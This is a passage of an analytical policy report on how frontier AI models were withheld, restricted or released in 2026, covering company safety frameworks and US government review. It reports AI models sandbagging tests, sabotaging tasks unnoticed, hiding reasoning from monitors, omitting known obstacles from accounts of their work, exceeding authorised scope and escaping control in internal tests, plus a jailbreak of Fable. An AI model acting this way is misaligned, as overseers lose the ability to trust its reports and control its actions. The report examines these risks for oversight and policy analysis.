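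By early August, OpenAI was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet its new controls. It encrypted saved versions of the model, monitored Astra whenever it operated tools, and required alignment tests before staff could use a new version. It also restricted internal use at first, then made Astra models more widely available to staff as coding agents. OpenAI later based its monitoring system for customers on the one it had built for employees, an example of learning from deployment before the public is involved.

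On 3 September OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme access to Astra, and said that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it within days. It kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as high risk. Two customers on the same plan may therefore get different help from it.

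OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed", so OpenAI may have had stronger models that it had not broadly deployed. The company judged Astra safe enough to sell while admitting that it was getting harder to check. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But its written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

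In early September, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, mentioned GPT-6's successor, GPT-6.1, as an existing model. Later that month OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the new version of its flagship model. OpenAI explained, according to Bloomberg, that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The following day OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, the new version of its cheaper model, at its developer conference.

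GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that developers and users on several paid plans got it the same day. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that this was its first external release to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI planned to reduce the model's cybersecurity refusals only for Daybreak Red, a smaller group that it approves separately.

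OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported on its work, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a related weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports, under "Blocker Deception", that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing what it had done. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse. But the September decision does not show that OpenAI will withhold a model until it has fully solved such a problem. Customers had also been waiting for seven weeks by then.

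### Google's short restriction and Meta's delay

Google announced its flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, when Koray Kavukcuoglu wrote that it was "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*). At first only selected testers, partners and government users could try it. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* describes Google's vetting programme, Fairwind, which began with cybersecurity organisations. Google admits only approved teams within each organisation and bars partners from reselling or sharing their access.

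Thirteen days later Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu announced. The web page's title described Argon as "for everyone", but Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that free Gemini users still could not use it. Google's own engineers had meanwhile been using the model, and Google says it increased the code that AI agents submit inside the company by more than 35% and cut the share of changes Google had to reverse by nearly a third. A two-week restriction is too short to change much for society, though it may give security teams time to fix the most urgent flaws.

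Google added three more Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November. TecAdmin lists all three as available to developers from their release dates and mentions no restricted stage. Google therefore did not make Argon's slow start a rule for every Gemini model.

In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. At the same time, he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

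### The debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic

These delays concerned particular models, but on 24 November Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models at all. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the discussions. They said that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the internal models could be released safely.

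The sources said the strongest models had become difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They attributed this to rapid progress in reasoning, which has improved the models in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. They also blamed reinforcement learning, which can encourage models to cheat to get around safety restrictions, and models that conceal their reasoning from the people monitoring them. One researcher said that if developers build models smarter than themselves, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

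People inside and outside the companies disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem. Others wanted the companies to use future frontier models only internally, and some wanted them to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people who knew what a release might involve feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

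A company could also choose an option between general release and complete secrecy, by keeping the model in house and letting outsiders use it only through products for business, science or mathematics. The public would learn very little about the model behind such products. Business Today, summarising the Axios report, adds that researchers see risks even in internal testing and use.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. It also said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither company denied that the debate was taking place or promised to keep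 releasing its best models.

The report gives outsiders a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it contains no test data. Mills does not say how often the internal models escape control, how large their lead is or what share of employees oppose release. Two dozen people are a small part of two companies that employ thousands, and those most alarmed may be the most willing to talk to a journalist. Some readers may also see the claim that a model is too powerful to release as good publicity for its developer.

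Other evidence supports parts of the account, though none of it shows that the newest models are uncontrollable. OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some monitoring of its reasoning, and the company has already scrapped one model over its behaviour. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph of pretraining progress includes an internal model clearly ahead of GPT-6.2. Mills also reports that the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from an unreleased research version of Claude, which the mathematician's announcement had not made clear.

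The most important qualification is that a debate does not mean a decision has been made. Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a new flagship model in the fifteen days before the article appeared. On the day it appeared, OpenAI was extending GPT-6.2 to everyday conversations in ChatGPT, according to iXBT's *OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех* (2026).

### Which models reached the public

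Excluding Meta's model, whose status is uncertain, the table contains nine releases or planned releases. Seven reached the public in some form. Withholding the other two did not end either series, as both companies soon released a related model. Fable 5 came out about nine weeks after Anthropic showed Mythos Preview to its partners, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra.

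Seven out of nine is probably too favourable, because the table can include only models that outsiders know by name. It leaves out the model that led the attack on Hugging Face and the three unreleased models that METR found at Anthropic. A company that quietly stopped releasing its best models could still have released every model it announced.

Public release also meant release to paying customers. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT customers, Google left free users out of Argon's release, and OpenAI gave no date for bringing GPT-6.2 to its Free and Go plans. Journalists, officials or criminals who want access can easily buy a subscription, but most casual chatbot users are adapting to weaker models. This matters for the iterative deployment argument, which relies on many people experiencing each new capability.

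### How long the public waited

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on its website 105 days after it began using Mythos internally, about half of GPT-4's lag. The comparison is rough because Fable 5 is a later model than the first version of Mythos. For GPT-6 Astra, the evidence shows only that the lag was at least about four weeks. OpenAI also had GPT-6.1 Astra for roughly ten weeks before the public got a newer Astra model.

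The public waited about half as long for Fable as for GPT-4, but Epoch AI's estimates suggest it was almost as far behind in capability. They imply that the best score on Epoch's index rose by around 7.4 points a year before progress sped up in 2024, and now rises by 14 points a year. At those rates, the seven-month wait for GPT-4 corresponds to a gap of 4.3 points, and the 105-day wait for Fable to a gap of 4.0. If Anthropic's internal models were already improving 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimates, the gap for Fable was nearly eight points.

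The partners-only stage became shorter during the year. It lasted about nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, but only days for GPT-6 Astra and thirteen days for Argon. One example from each company is too few to establish a trend. A company could also shorten this stage while lengthening internal testing, and outsiders would see only the shorter partners-only stage.

Except for the US government's interventions in June, the companies caused the known delays themselves, so they could also end them. Anthropic has carefully avoided committing itself either way. Mowshowitz quotes it telling investors that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

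### What the public versions left out

OpenAI and Anthropic removed particular abilities from their public models and left the rest largely intact. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and OpenAI sells Astra under one name with different levels of cyber access. This differs from the prediction that companies would keep their large models private and sell only smaller ones distilled from them. Someone who writes software or analyses contracts with Fable 5.2 gets experience with nearly the full strength of Anthropic's best released model.

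The public gets much less in cybersecurity, where both companies keep the least restricted versions for organisations they have approved. The restrictions have also spread from dangerous uses to commercially sensitive ones. Fable's safeguards cover distillation and frontier AI development, two categories that a company has an obvious interest in defining broadly.

A company can block only the abilities it knows about. OpenAI's tests found little progress in biology between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did worse on them than it could have. If he is right, the public version may contain abilities that OpenAI would have removed if it had seen them.

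## When governments decide who may use a model

OpenAI and Anthropic chose most of the restrictions on their public models themselves. But in June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw a model it had already released, and OpenAI limited a model to partners that officials had approved.

### Why a state might want a model for itself

A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to any state that spies on or fights others. The state might want to use the model before anyone else, deny it to foreign powers, or keep it secret, and only some of these aims conflict with public release.

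Early government access hardly conflicts with public release, because a government can test a model for a few weeks and the company can then sell it to everyone. Denying the model to foreigners is harder to reconcile with public release, unless the company checks who its customers are. Keeping the model secret rules out public release.

Suppose an intelligence agency knows of 100 undisclosed flaws in foreign computer systems. If defenders find and repair 2% of them each month, 78 are left after a year. If a public model helps defenders repair 10% each month, 28 are left. The agency therefore has a reason to keep such a model from the public. But the same repairs protect American banks and hospitals, so other parts of the government have a reason to want the model widely available.

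Exclusive use of a model becomes less valuable to a state as foreign developers catch up. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a state gains little by keeping a model to itself for longer than that. If AI research sped up so much that one American company got two years ahead, exclusive use would be worth far more to the US government.

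### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that governments will go further and take over AGI projects. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to automate AI research within a few years and superintelligence to follow soon afterwards, giving whoever had it a decisive military advantage. In his view, no state would leave such a technology to a start-up that could not keep Chinese spies out and whose leaders were not accountable to voters. He expected officials to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027 and the leading laboratories to join a national effort more or less voluntarily. The government might work with the companies as the Pentagon works with Lockheed Martin, without needing to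 own them. Such a project would probably end iterative deployment at the frontier, because the public would get only the models that officials chose to declassify.

The best argument against the forecast is that the government can get most of what it wants without running a project. It can ask for early access, sign contracts and restrict exports while investors pay for the chips. Anthropic and OpenAI have together committed to spend about $1.6 trillion, mostly on computing, and few officials would want the government to take on that expense.

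The government may also lack the necessary staff and legal powers. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that the Trump administration had done "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts" even for reviewing models, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that compulsory licensing of models would need a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress. Congress could pass one, just as it passed the Atomic Energy Act, which gave the government extensive control over nuclear research.

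Aschenbrenner was right about when officials would become alarmed. By December 2026 they had also intervened in releases and put the head of American intelligence in charge of AI policy. But there was no publicly known government AGI project, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, which is hard to reconcile with an imminent government takeover. His deadline is still one to two years away. If officials directed training runs or researchers needed security clearances, that would be much stronger evidence for his forecast than government control over who can buy a model.

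### The order of 2 June

In April, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the Trump administration had been considering reviews of new models since at least the spring. An early draft of its executive order would have made the reviews mandatory, and a later draft would have given the government 90 days to do them.

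The order that President Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was milder. Under it, agencies are to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. The order states that none of this authorises compulsory licensing.

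The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often described them as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners-only stage may last, so a general release could come much later. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing the partners. The classified test covers only cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model whose main danger is its knowledge of biology.

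The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could fail if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that on the day of the order, OpenAI called instead for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Decoder suspects that commercial interest played a part, since large companies can afford such reviews more easily than small ones.

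### How Fable 5 went offline

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because the ban took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company shut off both models for everyone.

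This was an export control, a legal restriction on foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It applied to Anthropic's foreign staff, so it restricted internal deployment as well as public release. American employees could presumably still use the models.

The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials had some reason to worry, since anyone who could remove all of Fable's safeguards would have Mythos.

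Anthropic replied that this jailbreak came nowhere near doing so. When it ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those already posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. WPXI, an American television station, quoted him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. He also called it "about the dumbest thing" the administration could do if it wanted to beat China.

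Stamos makes a strong case against this order, but a weaker one against governments having the power to issue such orders. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, and a government might then need to act within hours. Anthropic accepts that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a clear and fair process. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all releases across the industry, since no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak.

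Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. On 26 June officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. They lifted the controls on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

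The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the case, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, suggests that AI companies consider checking their users' nationality. If they do, a similar order in the future could bar foreigners without cutting off Americans. Such an order would cause less trouble at home, so officials might be more willing to issue one.

### Approved customers for GPT-5.6

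On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that around 20 organisations were approved. Officials wanted to find threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse before the model was widely available, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Quartz (2026) reports that the model's abilities in programming, biology and cybersecurity had drawn officials' attention. CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

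OpenAI's own tests were less alarming. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI agreed to the limited release because it expected this to be the best route to a wider release within weeks. It objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

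Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he disliked "the government picking the customers". This fits OpenAI's earlier call for mandatory tests. A test can establish whether a model is safe enough to sell, whereas a list of approved customers gives some businesses an advantage over their competitors. A list may still make sense for a few weeks if the approved customers protect systems that many other people depend on, but OpenAI did not say who the customers were.

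The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July, twelve days after the limited one, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. If the best models improve by 14 ECI points a year, a twelve-day delay amounts to about half a point of progress, and Fable's 19-day absence to about 0.7 points. The public therefore lost little capability in June, but the government had shown that it could halt a release without a new law or a published standard.

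### Whether the review is really voluntary

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing in all but name. It argues that no company will feel free to refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion and criticizes the process because nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. Khan described the approvals as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

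OpenAI may have complied for reasons other than fear, since it was already negotiating with officials about future releases. But a company with a model ready to sell has little to gain from testing whether a government request is really optional.

Critics also worry that officials will use this power against companies they dislike. Before the June order, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military uses of AI, and Anthropic sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that letting the government help choose partners could invite "weaponization" against disfavored companies. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but a secret process would make it hard for outsiders to detect.

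The record since July is more reassuring, because there is no sign that officials delayed any of the later flagship models. Either the reviews found nothing serious, or the companies settled any problems in private, or officials never reviewed some of these models.

### Review and oversight by December

The administration finished its review framework around the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. In September a coalition of groups from left and right asked the administration to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that most developers of open-source models had not seen it. A large company that knows the rules can prepare for a review during training,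 while a smaller one may learn them only after finishing its model.

The framework was still secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models it covers and whether participating companies may still share models with other governments. The second question matters because the UK AI Security Institute also tests American models before release, and helped test Fable's safeguards. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent. As of early December, outsiders could reconstruct the process only from the June order and the two cases that followed it.

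The administration has been more open about its agreement with the companies. On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 4 October, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members.

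Clayton's job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States' lead in superintelligence, according to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the task force will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. An intelligence chief is likely to hear early about what a new model could do for spying, so his appointment makes it more likely that officials will want access to some models before the public, though it does not show that they want to keep those models from the public.

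Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates they agreed:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for monitoring alignment, including whether models get into computer systems in unexpected ways |
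| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

None of these steps depends on a company releasing a model. If the auditors can examine unreleased models, the accord could cover failures like the Hugging Face attack, which a review before release would have missed. But the companies hire the auditors, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

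### Which legal duties begin at release

Laws that apply to AI companies often treat a model's release as the point where danger begins. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how far four sets of rules cover models that companies use only internally. The table covers the three that have become law, based on the paper's interpretation in January 2026, and adds the American duties that apply at release. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and later amendments may have changed details.

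| Law | Duties tied to release | Duties that reach internal deployment | Main gaps for internal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Detailed report on a model when the company puts it on the market | A general safety framework; reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life | The company decides which changes are large enough to need a new assessment |
| California's SB 53 | Published assessment of catastrophic risks | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | Nobody independent checks the summaries; no register of companies |
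| New York's RAISE Act | Similar published disclosures | Quarterly summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of developers | Nobody independent checks the summaries; no protection for whistleblowers |

The EU's position on internal models is the least clear. The EU AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, which suggests that it covers internal deployment. But it exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. A model that designs its successor might qualify for this exemption, but probably not if it also writes code for the company's products or reviews contracts.

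The California and New York laws explicitly mention internal use. Some of the duties they impose depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively", a word neither law defines. The laws also don't state which changes to a model require a new report between the quarterly ones. A company could therefore improve an internal model considerably before it had to tell the state.

Kwon and Casper's fourth example is a federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. As they read it, regulators could enforce it only against systems that a company released to outsiders, however dangerous its internal systems were. The bill is meant to address loss of control, among other risks, but it would not cover the models that outsiders are least able to observe.

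All these laws also depend on what companies tell regulators. Regulators can learn about a public model from user complaints, independent tests and news reports. They usually have none of these for an internal model, so they may not know enough to ask the right questions.

### Whether duties at release discourage release

If a legal duty applies only once a company releases a model, releasing the model becomes more expensive than keeping it internal. Whether that changes the company's decision depends on how the extra cost compares with what it would earn from the release.

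In the earlier example, a new model added $5 billion a year to a company's sales. If a risk report costs $5 million to prepare, the added sales cover it in about nine hours, so the report alone would not stop a release. A 30-day wait would cost about $410 million in lost sales, and the 90-day wait in the earlier draft of Trump's order would cost about $1.2 billion. If a better model replaces this one after six months, a 90-day wait takes up half the time the company had to sell it.

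These figures are upper limits, because a company can often run the government's review alongside its own tests. Uncertainty may deter a company more than the delay, because a 30-day review is easier to plan for than an order that takes a model away from every customer three days after launch.

So far, the laws do not seem to have stopped many releases. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California's law applied throughout 2026, yet most of that year's known frontier models reached the public. But a company that withheld a model because of these laws would have no reason to announce it.

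Government review is more likely to delay releases than to end them. A developer can usually keep using its model while officials review it. At the current pace, a 30-day delay would widen the gap between internal and public models by a little over one ECI point, and by more if research speeds up. This supports part of the AI Futures Project's complaint about rules on release.

Governments could avoid this by starting the review when a company first uses a model internally. The company would then face the same duty whether or not it released the model, and the review might be finished before the model was ready to sell. The June order takes a small step in this direction by letting developers ask the government about models still "under development". Kwon and Casper point out that other industries already work this way. American nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies submit trial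 plans before they start testing.

Earlier reviews would have drawbacks too. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would become a target for attackers. Officials would also learn what a model could do long before the public did. Companies would have less reason to hide strong models from regulators, but a government that wanted a model for itself could claim it before the public knew it existed.

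## What companies' safety rules say about stopping a release

Governments have delayed releases, but companies mostly set their own rules for when they might cancel one. A safety framework is a company's published rules for which protections each dangerous capability requires. Its halting conditions are the circumstances in which the company says it will not release a model or will stop developing it.

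### How a halting condition works

A company tests a model for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It compares the results with a capability threshold, the level at which its framework demands stronger protections. If the model has reached the threshold, the company checks whether those protections exist and work well enough. It then releases the model, releases a restricted version or holds the model back. The rule amounts to

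stop if capability ≥ threshold and protections < requirement.

A dangerous ability is therefore not enough to stop a release. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the highest cyber level in its framework and still sold it, because it judged the safeguards sufficient. When this rule does stop a release, it does so only until the safeguards are ready.

Each step depends on judgement. A test shows what a model can do only if the testers get its best performance out of it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks, and only seven include plans to do this. Results can also be ambiguous. For example, a company might consider a model dangerous if it succeeds at half of all tasks of a certain kind. If the model succeeds at 8 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%, so its true success rate could be above or below half.

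Most thresholds are also descriptions in words, though METR notes that xAI and Magic, an AI coding company, rely heavily on benchmark scores. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives "meaningful" help to a novice trying to make a known biological or chemical threat, so someone has to decide how much help is meaningful.

OpenAI had to make such a decision about Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that, based on test results and expert assessments, the company concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. OpenAI treated this uncertainty as a reason for stronger protections, though a less cautious company could have seen the same results and waited for proof.

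The requirement for protections is just as open to interpretation. OpenAI says its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published on an online forum, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because OpenAI does not say how sure it has to be that its safeguards meet this standard. One reviewer might accept safeguards that block 99% of dangerous requests, while another might insist on 99.99%.

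### Which frameworks can stop a release or a training run

METR compared the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Six companies have conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver have conditions only for halting deployment, and Magic and Nvidia only for halting development. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has neither. METR used Anthropic's policy from before its February 2026 rewrite, so the count is now out of date.

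OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could worsen existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. In biology, a model reaches Critical if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected equipment to make a regulated or new threat without human help.

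At High, OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing a model and suitable security while developing it, but it can keep using the model internally. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are enough and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's management decides. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight.

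The 2025 critique also noted that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI worked out much of that response only when Astra approached the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new rules for isolating such models from the internet and other systems. OpenAI also said it needed a broader approach than its current framework and would extend the framework to cover training and deployment together.

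Google DeepMind sets its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. The levels cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. A model that sped up AI research or resisted human control could therefore trigger a stop even if no customer had ever used it.

Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. But the version of its framework in METR's comparison covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would not have to stop developing a model that could automate AI research or deceive its developers unless the model also became dangerous in one of those areas. This is a serious gap because the strongest arguments for stopping near AGI concern automated AI research and deception.

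### How a rival's conduct can loosen the rules

OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. The reasoning is that criminals who can already use the rival's model would gain little from OpenAI's. This is true only if the rival's model is at least as capable in the dangerous area. OpenAI itself would also judge whether overall risk had increased. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards, a third company could cite OpenAI's model as a reason to relax its own.

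Rivals' models can also affect whether a company's model reaches a threshold, depending on the baseline the company uses to measure danger. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons uses a baseline without generative AI. Rivals' newer models do not change either comparison. Meta, however, asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's public model already offers the same help, Meta's model may not reach the threshold.

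The table summarises these rules. For Anthropic it gives the position since February 2026.

| Company | What triggers a stop | What the stop covers | How a rival can loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | Release at High; development as well at Critical | By releasing a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | Inadequate safeguards, if Anthropic has a significant lead | Development | By catching up |
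| Google DeepMind | A Critical Capability Level without adequate protections | Release and development | Not by changing the baseline for weapons |
| Meta | A critical risk that Meta cannot reduce | Release and development | By already offering the same dangerous help |

### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic used to have the clearest rule of any large developer for when to stop training or releasing models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original version, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models outgrow its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* confirms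 that the old promise covered development and deployment.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped this promise to stop. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic also replaced explicit references to pausing with softer terms, including OpenAI's phrase "iterative deployment".

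Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Risk Reports, which outside experts review. An appendix sets out commitments related to competitors. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to stop if it could not show that it had certain protections. It now has to explain the risks and what it is doing about them. The Risk Reports cover internal models, as METR's review of the section on automated research showed.

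There is a reasonable case for the change. If one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the public faces nearly the same danger and the company loses influence over the field. The old promise was also less binding than it looked, because Anthropic could revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. Publishing a report that outsiders can criticise may improve safety more than making a promise the company would abandon under pressure.

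But the new condition lets Anthropic continue when companies are close together, which is when competition is strongest. Leads at the frontier have been short, so Anthropic may rarely have one it considers significant. OpenAI's clause at least requires a rival to have released something dangerous, whereas a rival can end Anthropic's lead just by making progress in AI research.

A pause that depends on what rivals do can also end quickly. In September, after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz proposed in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic hold back new models at the level of Opus or Mythos until about the end of the year. He made an exception if OpenAI upgraded Astra or Sol, or if someone else caught up. Read literally, that exception applied almost at once, because OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol the day after it announced Astra's cancellation.

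### OpenAI's new requirements for training

A rule that applies only at release leaves a company free to use a dangerous model itself. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began applying some of its conditions earlier. It now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, in addition to safety reviews before internal use and release. In November, OpenAI said these rules "slow the pace of model releases" but give it more confidence to proceed.

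The rules also leave less computing power for research. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks, though this varies greatly between tasks. With a fixed number of chips, a company that monitored everything at that rate could run about 17% less model activity. OpenAI also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment to find weaknesses.

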